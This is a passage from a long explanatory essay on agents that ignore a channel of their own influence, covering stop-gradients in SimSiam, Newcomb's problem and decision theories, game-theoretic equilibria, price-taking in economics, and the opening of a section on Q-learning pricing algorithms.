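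Chen and He trained SimSiam on ImageNet, a collection of images in 1,000 categories, and measured how accurately a simple classifier could identify an image's category from SimSiam's representation of it. With the stop-gradient, accuracy was 67.7%. When they removed the stop-gradient and changed nothing else, the program quickly reached the lowest possible training error by producing the same output for every image, and accuracy fell to 0.1%, the rate for random guessing.

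The stop-gradient isn't enough by itself. Removing the predictor also reduced accuracy to 0.1%. Without the predictor, when the views swap roles, each half of the calculation restores the gradient path that the other cuts, so together they give the same direction as the full gradient at half the size.

### Why the stop-gradient prevents collapse

A version with single numbers in place of images shows how the two parts work together. Let the two views be numbers u and v, each with an average of 0 and an average square of 1, and let their average product be 0.8. The encoder multiplies each view by a, and the predictor multiplies the result by b. The prediction is then b·a·u and the target is a·v. The program tries to minimize half the average squared difference between them, which works out to

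½a²(b² − 1.6b + 1)

The best predictor is b = 0.8, which leaves an error of 0.18a². This error is zero only at a = 0, which is collapse. The table splits the slope of the error with respect to a into the part from the prediction and the part from the target. A positive slope means training shrinks a.

| | Slope through the prediction | Slope through the target |
|---|---|---|
| Best predictor (b = 0.8) | 0 | 0.36a |
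| No predictor (b = 1) | 0.2a | 0.2a |

With the best predictor, the gradient that drives collapse flows entirely through the target, so a stop-gradient on the target removes it and *a* stays constant. With no predictor, half of that gradient flows through the prediction, so the stop-gradient only slows the collapse.

Similar results hold for larger linear networks, which only multiply and add. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs* (Tian, Chen and Ganguli, 2021) proves under mild conditions that a linear version of SimSiam without the stop-gradient shrinks all the encoder's weights to zero. *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) studies programs that learn to predict their own representation of the next state. It proves that, with a stop-gradient and a predictor that is always optimal, the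 vectors that make up the representation can rotate but keep their lengths and the angles between them, so vectors that start out different can't merge. In simulations on 100 random environments, the vectors began to merge when the researchers removed the stop-gradient or added noise to the predictor.

Avoiding collapse doesn't guarantee a useful representation. When Tian and colleagues set a linear predictor directly to its estimated optimum during training, accuracy on a smaller image collection was at most about 41%, compared with 74–75% for a linear predictor trained in the ordinary way. Tang and colleagues partly explain why useful representations can emerge. When the probability of moving between any two states is the same either way, the rotation tends toward directions that carry more information about which state comes next.

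Other explanations focus on how the outputs for different images relate to one another. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) finds that part of SimSiam's gradient pushes outputs away from their common average. Liu, Suganuma and Okatani argue in *Bridging the Gap from Asymmetry Tricks to Decorrelation Principles* that the stop-gradient and predictor together make the representation's features less correlated. When they replaced the stop-gradient with an explicit penalty for correlated features, they got comparable results on ImageNet. So a better objective, optimized in full, can provide the same benefit without ignoring a channel.

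Chen and He proposed that SimSiam is a form of alternating optimization similar to k-means. In their account, the program stores a representation for each image, trains the encoder to match the stored representations, and then updates them. As the account predicts, training still worked when the program updated the stored representations only every 10 or 100 steps, and accuracy improved slightly. But Chen and He said this doesn't explain why SimSiam avoids collapse. Collapse is a perfect solution to the shared objective, so steady progress on that objective doesn't prevent it. They guessed that a randomly initialized network starts far from collapse and that alternating steps don't easily reach it.

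The actual procedure appears to have no single objective. *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Ponce, Terver and colleagues, 2025) proved that, in general, training with a stop-gradient does not follow the gradient of any smooth function. The proof uses the test that ruled out a common function for xy and −xy. The single-number version also fails this test. With the stop-gradient, the slope for a is ab(b − 0.8) and the slope for b is a²(b − 0.8). The first changes with b at the rate a(2b − 0.8), but the second changes with a at a different rate, a(2b − 1.6).

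Ponce and colleagues also proved that in linear networks, minimizing the original error always leads to collapse, while the solutions that stop-gradient training can settle at are generally stable. They did not prove that training will reach a useful solution. In 10,000 simulations of a small linear system with random settings, stop-gradient training avoided collapse 82.0% of the time, and a variant whose target is a slowly updated copy of the encoder avoided it 92.8% of the time.

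When Ponce and colleagues tested the two methods on real videos, neither converged or minimized the original error over 300,000 training steps. Action-recognition accuracy rose at first under both methods, then leveled off with the slowly updated copy and declined with the plain stop-gradient. The networks had learned something useful, but the researchers could not say what the procedure was optimizing.

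## What decision theories and equilibria hold fixed

A programmer uses a stop-gradient to choose which quantities training will treat as constant. Theories of rational choice include a similar rule. An agent compares options by imagining taking each one, and the rule specifies what stays the same across these imagined choices. Decision theories differ mainly in this rule, and so do the kinds of equilibrium in game theory.

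Holding the wrong things fixed leads to silly choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether they are going to pass the exam or fail it. The student holds the result fixed, although studying affects it.

### Intervening and observing

Causal decision theory holds fixed whatever the agent's choice doesn't cause. Judea Pearl's do-operator makes this precise. A causal model has an equation for each variable, giving its value in terms of its direct causes and a random disturbance. In a diagram of the model, an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (Galles and Pearl, 2013) defines the action do(X = x) as replacing the equation for X with X = x. This cuts every arrow into X and leaves the other equations unchanged. Conditioning on X = x instead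 keeps all the equations and considers only the cases in which X equals x.

Their example is a garden sprinkler. The season affects both whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on. Someone who sees the sprinkler on can infer that the season is probably dry and that it probably didn't rain, but someone who turns it on can't. Suppose the dry and wet seasons are equally likely, the sprinkler is on 80% of the time in the dry season and 20% in the wet one, and the chance of rain is 10% in the dry season and 50% in the wet one. The probability of rain is then

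- after seeing the sprinkler on: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18
- after turning it on: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30

Seeing the sprinkler on raises the probability of the dry season from 0.5 to 0.8, while turning it on leaves that probability at 0.5.

*A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof of this difference for the simplest case, in which one cause has two effects and neither effect influences the other. Forcing one effect to take any value leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged, whereas observing that value generally changes them.

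### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published a decision problem with this structure in 1969 and named it after its inventor, the physicist William Newcomb. An agent can take only an opaque box, or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already predicted what the agent will do. If the predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box, it put $1,000,000 inside. Otherwise it left the box empty.

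| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by its probability conditional on the act:

- one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000

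An evidential agent therefore takes one box. It would do the same with any predictor that is right more than 50.05% of the time.

Causal decision theory uses the probabilities that hold when the agent intervenes on its own act. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's way of thinking causes both its choice and the prediction. The do-operator cuts the arrow into the choice, so the agent's probability p that the opaque box is full is the same for both acts. Taking only that box is then worth 1,000,000p, and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000. Taking both is worth 1,000 more whatever p is, so a causal agent takes both.

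### Choosing the states

The philosophers David Lewis and Brian Skyrms formulated causal decision theory without the do-operator. Lewis used "dependency hypotheses", each of which is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does. The agent may not know which hypothesis is true, but its act can't change which one is. Newcomb's problem has two: the million is there whatever I do, or the box is empty whatever I do. The value of an act A is then

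Σ_K P(K) · u(A, K)

where K ranges over the hypotheses. As Joyce (2009) explains, an agent that maximizes this quantity treats information about its own acts as irrelevant, except where it indicates what those acts are likely to cause.

Skyrms separated the factors that the agent can't influence, K, from those that it can, C:

Σ_K P(K) · Σ_C P(C | K, A) · u(C, K, A)

The probabilities of K stay constant across acts, while the probabilities of C vary. For the student, the exam's difficulty belongs in K and the result belongs in C, so the value assigned to studying reflects the improved chance of passing at each level of difficulty.

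An agent's choice can depend entirely on which states it holds fixed. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem uses the states "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", with probabilities fixed at 0.99 and 0.01. Taking one box has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both has an expected value of $11,000, so the agent takes one. It uses the same payoffs and the same form of calculation as a causal agent, but it holds the predictor's accuracy fixed and lets the contents of the box vary with its choice. Lewis excluded such states because whether the predictor is right depends on what the agent does.

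### Ratifiability

Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory, looked for a way to recommend taking both boxes while still using conditional probabilities. His idea, ratifiability, distinguishes deciding on an act from performing it. An option is ratifiable if an agent who has decided on it, and treats that decision as evidence about the prediction, finds that no other act looks better.

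| The agent has decided to take | Chance the opaque box is full | Value of taking one | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Both boxes | 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |

An agent that has decided to take one box would gain $1,000 by switching, so only taking both boxes is ratifiable. Taking both is the same kind of fixed point that the price-taking firm reached at x = 3. Like the firm, the agent could have expected a higher payoff from a choice that is not a fixed point.

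Some problems have no ratifiable option. In a well-known story, Death has predicted whether a man will go to Damascus or Aleppo and is waiting for him in the predicted city. Whichever city the man decides on, he expects to be safer in the other. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* grants that ratifiability is important but argues that causal decision theory doesn't need it as an extra test.

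Ellery Eells tried to reach the same choice by giving the agent more self-knowledge. If an agent knows the beliefs and desires that will produce its choice, it learns nothing more about the prediction from the choice. The agent considers the box equally likely to be full whichever act it chooses, so even an evidential agent takes both boxes. This is called the tickle defense because it assumes that the agent can feel its own motives. But an agent may not know its motives, or the predictor may know more about how the agent decides than the agent does, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

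### Updateless choice

Evidential agents still hold fixed what they have observed. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. An agent that sees the million is certain the money is there, whatever the agent does next. Causal and evidential agents therefore both take everything, so they rarely see the million.

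Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this restriction too. An updateless agent chooses a policy, meaning a rule for what to do after each possible observation, that has the highest expected payoff according to the probabilities the agent had before it observed anything. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, a policy of leaving the $1,000 only when the million is visible has an expected payoff of 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010, compared with $11,000 for always taking everything.

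| Theory | What stays fixed while the agent compares options | Opaque box | Visible million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Everything the act doesn't cause | Takes both | Takes both |
| Evidential | What the agent has observed | Takes one | Takes both |
| Updateless | The probabilities from before any observation | Takes one | Takes one |

The theory is harder to accept when the agent already knows it was unlucky. Suppose a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it pays $10,000 to anyone it expects would have paid $100 on tails. On tails, it asks for the $100. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ($10,000 − $100)/2 = $4,950, so an updateless agent pays when asked, even though it then knows that the coin came up tails and that it will get nothing in return.

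It is also unclear how to apply the theory to mathematical facts. An agent that has worked out a sum would have to choose as if it didn't know the answer, and it isn't obvious what probabilities it should use. In *Partial Agency*, Demski wrote that nobody knew how to think about updateless choice in such cases, beyond saying that some strategies update more than others.

### Does the prediction count as influence?

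Causal theorists deny that they ignore a channel. They argue that the opaque box is already full or empty, so the agent's choice x has no effect on its contents y. In the two-channel formula, g′(x) is therefore zero, and they leave nothing out. A friend who could see into the box would advise taking both boxes, whether the opaque one was full or empty.

Medical examples support this view. Suppose a gene causes both an illness and a taste for some harmless food. People who eat the food are ill more often, so abstaining is evidence of good health. But abstaining doesn't change anyone's genes, so a person who abstains for this reason gives up the food without lowering their risk. The tickle defense is plausible here, since a person who notices the craving already has evidence of the gene, whether or not they eat.

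The best-known argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up richer. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* puts it as "It is better to be rich than poor." Causal theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality. They can agree that, before the predictor acts, it is worth cultivating a disposition to take one box, because the disposition causes the predictor to fill the box. For the same reason, a causal agent that could rewrite itself in advance might do so. Causal theorists still maintain that taking both is the rational act once the boxes are in place.

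Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, develops this reply by distinguishing doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. People who take one box usually face a full box, so they had a better opportunity. Wells then describes a new problem and argues that a similar argument from riches, this time against evidential decision theory, is sound there. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out a drawback of causal decision theory, which is that a rational agent sometimes chooses an act that is less desirable, by the evidential measure, than another it could have chosen.

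The case for taking one box is stronger when the prediction comes from a copy of the agent. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) consider two robots that run the same program and have had the same experiences. If one robot holds the other's choice fixed while varying its own, it imagines one program giving two different outputs from the same input, which is impossible if the program is deterministic. Whether the robot controls one choice or two depends on where we draw the boundary around "yourself".

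Pearl's diagrams don't settle this. *Decision theory*, a post about using them to model choice, finds three plausible ways to do so, one of them "timeless". We can make the cut at the act or at the computation that determines both the act and the prediction. If we cut at the computation, the prediction varies with the choice and the agent takes one box. This argument is much weaker if the predictor relies only on statistics about people with the agent's background, because such a prediction doesn't depend on the agent's computation.

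An agent also can't hold everything fixed, because its own choice is one of the facts about the world. If it is certain that it won't take $10, the probability of any outcome conditional on taking the $10 is undefined (0/0). Demski and Garrabrant show that logical reasoning doesn't avoid the problem. They describe a program that chooses between $5 and $10 and can prove theorems about itself. It takes the $5 if it can prove that doing so pays some amount and that taking the $10 pays less. Otherwise it takes the $10. Given enough time, the program finds a proof that taking the $5 pays $5 and taking the $10 pays nothing, so it takes the $5. The claim about the $10 is true only because the program never takes it, and in logic anything follows from a false assumption.

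*Dependency Equilibria*, by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, cites a 2020 survey of 1,071 philosophers on Newcomb's problem, in which 39% accepted or leaned toward taking both boxes and 31% toward taking one.

### Nash equilibrium and the game of chicken

In a game, an agent can also hold the other players' strategies fixed. At a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. With two players, equilibrium strategies x and y satisfy U_1(x, y) ≥ U_1(x′, y) for every alternative x′, and the same condition holds for the second player with x fixed.

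In chicken, two drivers head toward each other and each can swerve or go straight. The table gives one driver's payoffs.

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0 | −1 |
| Go straight | +1 | −10 |

There are two equilibria in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which both choose at random. If a driver goes straight with probability p and the other does so with probability q, the driver's expected payoff is

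U(p, q) = p − q − 10pq

With q held fixed, the slope in p is 1 − 10q, which is zero at q = 0.1. So each driver goes straight 10% of the time, they crash 1% of the time, and each gets −0.1 on average.

*Partial Agency* uses Nash equilibrium as its example of a stop-gradient. Let p and q be the probabilities that the first and second drivers go straight. If the second driver knows p and reacts to it, p affects the first driver's payoff both directly and through q, but the equilibrium condition counts only the direct effect. Demski points out that a driver can win by going straight more often than at equilibrium. If the second driver plays the best response to p, they go straight when p is below 0.1 and swerve when it is above. The first driver's payoff is then −1 − 9p when p is below 0.1 and p when it is above. Raising p from 0.09 to 0.11 changes the payoff from −1.81 to +0.11, and always going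 straight gives +1.

### Stackelberg leadership

The driver who always goes straight is a Stackelberg leader. A Stackelberg leader chooses x to maximize U_1(x, g(x)), where g(x) is the follower's best reply. The follower gets −1 in this game.

The main difficulty is that this solution needs a leader. The follower must see the commitment and believe it before choosing, and the leader must be unable to back out. If both drivers commit to going straight, each gets −10. Anticipating the other driver's reply helps only if that driver isn't trying to do the same.

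### Conjectural variations

Economists have also modeled firms that guess how a rival will respond. In this approach, called conjectural variations, a firm assumes that the rival will change y by r units for each unit by which the firm changes x. It then sets

U_x + r · U_y = 0

This is the two-channel formula with an assumed number r in place of the true slope g′(x). Suppose two firms sell x and y units at a price of 12 − x − y and have no costs, so each firm's profit is the number of units it sells times the price. If both firms assume the same r, each sells 12/(3 + r) units.

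| r | What each firm assumes about its rival | Sales per firm | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matches any change | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| 0 | Doesn't respond (Nash) | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| −1/2 | Offsets half of any change | 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52 |
| −1 | Offsets all of any change | 6 | 0 | 0 |

A guess of −1/2 is correct if the rival best-responds while treating the firm's sales as fixed. A single firm that moved first against such a rival would sell 6 units and earn 18, and the rival would earn 9. When both firms make this guess, each is wrong about the other, and both earn less than they would at the Nash equilibrium. Pairs of LOLA learners make a similar mistake when each assumes that the other is naive.

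Critics object that if both firms choose once and simultaneously, neither can respond to the other, so r describes a reaction that never happens. Because r could be almost anything, the approach can also fit almost any outcome. One way to restrict r is to require each firm's guess to match how its rival would actually adjust. A firm with guess r sells (12 − x)/(2 + r) when the other sells x, so the guess is right only if r = −1/(2 + r), which gives r = −1. Each firm then thinks its own sales can't change the price, and the price is the competitive one, zero, which equals the cost of production.

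### Dependency equilibrium

Another option is to let a player's beliefs about the others vary with the act it is considering. Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, proposes an equilibrium concept that does this. In a Nash equilibrium, any act a that a player might choose satisfies

Σ_b P(b) · u(a, b) ≥ Σ_b P(b) · u(a′, b)

for every alternative a′, where b is the other player's act. In a dependency equilibrium, the condition is

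Σ_b P(b | a) · u(a, b) ≥ Σ_b P(b | a′) · u(a′, b)

and both players' conditional probabilities come from one joint distribution. (If an act has probability zero, Spohn defines its conditional probabilities by approaching zero through small positive values.) The older notion of correlated equilibrium lies between the two and uses P(b | a) on both sides. It suits drivers who obey a traffic light. A driver who considers running a red light holds fixed that the others have a green one.

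Spohn wanted to show that cooperation can be rational in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Suppose also that each player cooperates half the time, and believes the other will cooperate with probability 3/4 if they themselves cooperate and 1/4 if they defect. Cooperating is worth 3/4 × 2 = 1.5, and defecting is worth 1/4 × 3 + 3/4 × 1 = 1.5, so the two acts are equally good. With stronger dependence, both players can cooperate for certain and get 2.

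Spohn also proves that a pure outcome is a dependency equilibrium if both players like it at least as much as some Nash equilibrium. In chicken, mutual swerving qualifies because it gives each driver 0, while the mixed Nash equilibrium gives each −0.1. Each driver expects the other to swerve if they swerve themselves. If they go straight, they expect the other to go straight 10% of the time, which gives them an expected payoff of −0.1.

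The drivers act independently, but Spohn and colleagues argue that a common cause can still correlate their acts, so these beliefs don't require either act to influence the other. The two criminals in the original prisoner's dilemma had a long career together before the police separated them, so their ways of thinking may have shaped each other. This explains why their choices might be correlated, but it doesn't refute the causal theorist, who would cut the arrow from that shared history to the present choice. Spohn concedes that players are free to break the link between them, and that they defect if they do.

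Dependency equilibrium also predicts little by itself. In the prisoner's dilemma above, for any payoff from 1 to 2, there is a dependency equilibrium in which both players get that payoff, and other games have very bad equilibria. Without an account of where the conditional probabilities come from, we can't tell which equilibrium to expect.

### Kantian equilibrium

In *A theory of cooperation in games with an application to market socialism*, Roemer (2019) replaces Nash players, who ask what happens if they alone act differently, with Kantian players, who ask what they would like everyone to do. In a simple Kantian equilibrium, everyone chooses the x that maximizes U(x, x, …, x). In chicken, U(p, p) = −10p², so both drivers always swerve. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents (extended abstract)* (2021) notes that research on superrationality and research on team reasoning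 also arrived at this equilibrium.

If players differ, they may disagree about what everyone should do, so Roemer has them consider proportional changes. At a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium, no player would prefer that everyone scale their action by the same factor, so U_i(t·x_1, …, t·x_n) is highest at t = 1 for every player i. In the additive version, everyone adds the same amount instead. For two players, the additive condition is U_x + U_y = 0, the same as a conjectural variation with r = 1. A Kantian player needn't believe that the others will follow, because the player uses the common change only to judge the action.

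Kantian equilibrium avoids some of the waste in Nash equilibrium. Suppose several people fish in one lake, and each is better off the less the others fish. In a simple Kantian equilibrium, everyone fishes for the same length of time, and nobody would rather have everyone fish for some other length of time. It follows that no other set of fishing times could make somebody better off and nobody worse off. If there were such a set and its times were unequal, the person who fished least would do even better if everyone else cut back to their level, so they would prefer that common level to the equilibrium. If its times were equal, anyone it made better off would prefer it as the common level. Both cases contradict the definition.

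This doesn't always mean full cooperation. In one prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 0 if both cooperate and −1/4 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets −1/2. Kantian players would each cooperate with probability 2/3 and get 1/12 on average, because a lone defector gains more than a lone cooperator loses. The efficiency result also applies only to the players. The two firms above would each sell 3 units, as a cartel would, at their customers' expense.

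The main objection is free-riding. Roemer grants that Nash equilibrium is the rational solution to a game that people play only once, and argues that Kantian reasoning makes sense where experience or custom has built trust. Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization*, examine what happens without that trust. In their game, two people contribute to a public good, and each benefits from the total but pays only for their own contribution. If each person's benefit equals the total and the cost of contributing x is x²/2, a Nash player always contributes 1. Two Nash players each get a net benefit of 1.5, while two Kantian players each contribute 2 and get 2. Against a Nash player, a Kantian contributes about 1.62 and gets 1.31, while the Nash player gets 2.12.

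Sloev and Lianos show that this result depends on the baseline from which the Kantian scales contributions. Suppose a Kantian scales only the part of each contribution above the Nash level of 1. A Nash player contributes nothing above that level, so scaling leaves their contribution unchanged and the Kantian has to treat it as fixed. The Kantian's best response is then to contribute 1, which gives both players 1.5. Two Kantians can still get 2 each if they settle on the better of the two outcomes that pass the test. A Kantian who uses this baseline never does worse than a Nash player would in the same match, as long as the players can tell which type they are facing.

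## Price-takers and price-setters

Many economic models assume that buyers and sellers ignore a channel of influence, so economists have a well-developed theory of when an agent can safely do so. A price-taker chooses how much to buy or sell as if its choice could not move the price. A price-setter takes its effect on the price into account, even if it only chooses a quantity and the market determines the price.

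Suppose a firm sells q units at a price of P, and each unit costs c to make. Its profit is (P − c)q. If it sells slightly more, its profit changes, per extra unit, by

P − c + q · dP/dq

This is the two-channel slope again, with price as the variable that responds. P − c is the margin on the extra unit, and q · dP/dq is the loss on the units the firm already sells, because the extra unit lowers the price. A price-setter counts both terms, while a price-taker counts only P − c.

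### What a price-taker gives up

Antoine Augustin Cournot published the standard model in 1838. Several firms choose their quantities at the same time, and the price depends on their total sales, Q. Suppose the price is 12 − Q and each unit costs 2 to make. Then dP/dq is −1, so a price-setter raises its output until its margin, P − 2, equals q. With N identical firms, each sells 10/(N + 1) units and the price is 2 + 10/(N + 1). If the firms were price-takers, they would raise output until the price fell to 2, regardless of N.

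Suppose all N firms take the price as given, each sells 10/N units, and none makes a profit. One firm then takes its own effect on the price into account, while the others leave their sales unchanged. It halves its sales, which raises the price to 2 + 5/N and earns it a profit of 25/N². This is the profit it was losing by taking the price as given.

| Number of firms | Price if all are price-setters | Gain to one firm that stops taking the price as given | Gain as a share of its earlier revenue |
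|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 25 | 125% |
| 9 | 3 | 0.31 | 14% |
| 99 | 2.10 | 0.0026 | 1.3% |

The slope dP/dq is −1 in every row, so an extra unit from one of 99 firms lowers the price as much as an extra unit from a monopolist. The price drop matters less to the small firm because it sells few units, and its competitors bear most of the lost revenue.

The firms as a group still have a lot at stake. Nine firms would earn 25 in total if they acted as one, 9 as independent price-setters and nothing as price-takers. Their customers do better under price-taking. At a price of 2, customers pay 50 less in total than the most they would have paid for what they buy, compared with 12.5 less at the monopoly price of 7. Their gain of 37.5 is more than the 25 that the firms give up.

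### Large markets

According to HET Website's *Atoms Revisited*, Cournot appealed to large numbers so that nobody could influence their own price. But in a market with finitely many traders, each still has some influence. In *Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, Aumann (1964) pointed out that economists had assumed perfect competition while using models that contradicted it.

Aumann's solution was to assume one trader for every point on the line from 0 to 1. Adding up their trades then means taking an integral, and changing a function at a single point doesn't change its integral, so each trader's influence is exactly zero. This is an idealization, like treating a fluid as continuous when it consists of separate molecules.

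Aumann used this model to compare price-taking with free bargaining. An allocation of goods is in the core if no group of traders could all do better by trading only among themselves. This definition doesn't involve prices and makes sense even for two or three traders. In Aumann's market, the core contains exactly the allocations that price-taking can produce, so traders who can make any deal with anyone end up with an allocation that price-taking could also produce. The result doesn't hold for any finite number of traders, because the core then usually contains other allocations too.

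Traders in this ideal market aren't partial agents, because they have no influence on prices to ignore. Aumann gave General Motors as an example of a trader too large for the model. A company like that would be a partial agent if it knew how its output moved prices and still chose its output as if they were fixed.

Postlewaite and Roberts (1976), in *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies*, found that price-taking is generally not a trader's best reply to the rest of a finite market, but that the gain from taking its influence on prices into account goes to zero as the number of traders grows. The gain goes to zero if the market grows by replication, adding copies of the same traders, or if it approaches a market in which equilibrium prices respond continuously to small changes. Without some such condition, a trader with a tiny share might move the market from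 one equilibrium price to a very different one, and so gain a lot.

To account for its effect on the price, a firm has to estimate how demand responds, which takes time and money. If the estimate costs one of the 99 firms more than the 0.0026 it would gain, even a full optimizer would take the price as given.

A producer with a small share of sales can still move the price if it has private information, because other traders draw conclusions from what it does. *On Price-Taking Behavior in Asymmetric Information Economies* studies a market with a few informed producers and finds that prices can't reveal everything the producers know, because if they did, the producers would have reason to act differently. Replicating the market reduces what the paper calls each producer's "informational size", and therefore its influence on the price.

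### Optimizing first and imposing consistency afterward

The "big K, little k" method is a standard way to build price-taking into a macroeconomic model. K stands for the economy's total capital and k for one firm's or household's. QuantEcon's online lecture *Rational Expectations Equilibrium* explains the method using output, with Y for the industry and y for a typical firm. The modeler finds the firm's best y while treating Y as beyond the firm's control, and only then sets Y equal to y, because all the firms are alike.

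The result depends on whether the modeler sets Y = y before or after taking the slope of profit. In the earlier example, where the price is 6 minus sales and the cost is half the square of output, taking the slope with Y fixed and then setting Y = y gives the price-taker's output, 3. Setting Y = y first gives the monopolist's output, 2. For this reason, QuantEcon warns against making the substitution too early. A stop-gradient on the price has the same effect as taking the slope before substituting.

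In a model with one firm that ignores its effect on the price, the firm represents a very large number of identical firms. Each of them has a negligible effect on the total, so none is ignoring anything important. The model describes a partial agent only if it is read literally.

The method also works when firms have to plan ahead. In QuantEcon's main example, changing output is costly, so each firm has to forecast future prices, which means forecasting what the industry will produce. Suppose every firm believes that industry output next period will be 95.5 + 0.95Y, where Y is current output. If they all act on this belief, next period's output is actually 96.9 + 0.954Y, so the belief is wrong. In a rational expectations equilibrium, the firms' belief produces the behavior it describes. Here that belief is about 95.1 + 0.952Y, and output eventually settles at 2,000. A monopolist facing the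 same demand would settle at 1,000.

Repeatedly replacing the belief with the behavior it produces may not lead to the equilibrium, and in some examples the beliefs move further and further away. Economists can instead find the equilibrium path of output by working out what a planner would choose to maximize the combined benefit to firms and customers, because the two paths are the same. In the static example, the combined benefit is 6x − x², which is highest at x = 3. So a group of price-takers, each optimizing profit through only one channel, can produce the same result as a single full optimizer with a different payoff.

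### Traders who know that they move the price

Price-taking is harder to defend in models of financial markets. In these models, each trader has some private information about what an asset is worth and also learns from the price, which reflects other traders' information through their orders. Every trader therefore understands that orders move prices, but in the competitive version of the model, each trader chooses an order as if it had no effect on the price.

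In 1980, Martin Hellwig objected to models in which traders know that their trades affect the price and use that knowledge to interpret the price, but ignore it when they choose how much to trade. He called such traders "schizophrenic". When there are finitely many of them, they are clear examples of partial agents.

*Informed Speculation with Imperfect Competition* (Kyle, 1989) removed the inconsistency by having every trader account for their own effect on the price. Each trader submits a schedule of how much they would buy or sell at every price, and each schedule is a best response to the others.

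A simplified version shows how this changes a trader's order. Suppose a trader thinks that an asset is worth v and buys x units at a price of p. Holding x units exposes the trader to risk, which the trader treats as a cost of ax²/2. A price-taker buys (v − p)/a units. If each extra unit raises the price by b, a trader who counts this buys only

(v − p)/(a + b)

With v = 110, p = 100 and a = b = 1, the price-taker buys 10 units and the other trader buys 5. The other trader reacts less to what it knows, so its order reveals less of that knowledge.

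Kyle found that prices are less informative than in the competitive model, even when that model predicts fully informative prices. One such case is when traders become indifferent to risk. As *a* approaches zero, the price-taker's order grows without limit unless the price equals v, so the price has to reflect what the trader knows. The order of a trader who accounts for their effect on the price stays finite, approaching (v − p)/b.

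This also helps explain why anyone pays for information. If the price already revealed everything, a trader could learn it for free, and nobody would pay for research. Because the traders in Kyle's model hold back, they keep some of the profit from what they know. The model therefore reasonably explains why traders pay for research, even when they don't mind risk.

Kyle found that a market may not become perfectly competitive even when its traders are small. In *Information and Competition with Speculation and Hedging*, Lee and Kyle (2017) measure competition by comparing what a trader trades with what a price-taker would trade. In the example above, the ratio is 5/10. In their model, a market can't be both perfectly competitive and fully informative, even with infinitely many traders.

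### Imitation can produce price-taking

Selection can produce price-taking even in a market with only two firms, where each has a large effect on the price. Fernando Vega-Redondo proved this in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (1997). In his model, firms in a Cournot market copy the output of whichever firm earned the most, and occasionally try something else at random. If these experiments are rare, the firms produce the price-taking output nearly all the time.

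Suppose two firms face a price of 12 − Q and a unit cost of 2, as before. Each sells 4 units, so the price is 4 and each earns 8. Then one firm tries selling 5 units.

| Sales | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 8 and 8 |
| 5 and 4 | 3 | 5 and 4 |
| 5 and 5 | 2 | 0 and 0 |
| 5 and 6 | 1 | −5 and −6 |

The experiment reduces the firm's profit from 8 to 5, but its rival's profit falls further, to 4. The rival sees that the larger firm is doing better and copies it, and both end up earning nothing.

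They then stay there. If one firm raises its sales to 6, it loses more than its rival and returns to 5. If it cuts its sales to 4, its profit rises from 0 to 4, but its rival's rises to 5. The firm copies its rival and returns to 5, giving up the gain. In general, a firm that moves from 5 to some other quantity q earns (q − 5)² less than its rival.

Both firms sell at the same price, so a price change affects their margins equally. Comparing their profits shows which quantity is better at the current price, but not how either firm affected that price. Firms that imitate the more profitable one therefore learn to respond to the margin, but not to keep the price up. This is one answer to the partial agency paradox, since imitation selects for earning more than other firms, which a firm can do without earning a high profit.

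The result depends on what each firm compares its profit with. If each firm served a separate town and copied the most profitable firm in any town, the firms would end up selling the monopolist's quantity, because each would bear the whole effect of its sales on the price. A firm that compared its profit with its own past profit would also notice that moving from 4 to 5 had reduced its profit by 3.

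### Pricing algorithms can learn to count their rivals' reactions

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let learning programs set prices in a simulated market. In the basic setup, two firms sold similar products and chose prices repeatedly. Each firm used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which a program keeps a table of the estimated long-run payoff from each action in each situation. Here the situation was the prices both firms had charged in the previous period. The programs could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate.

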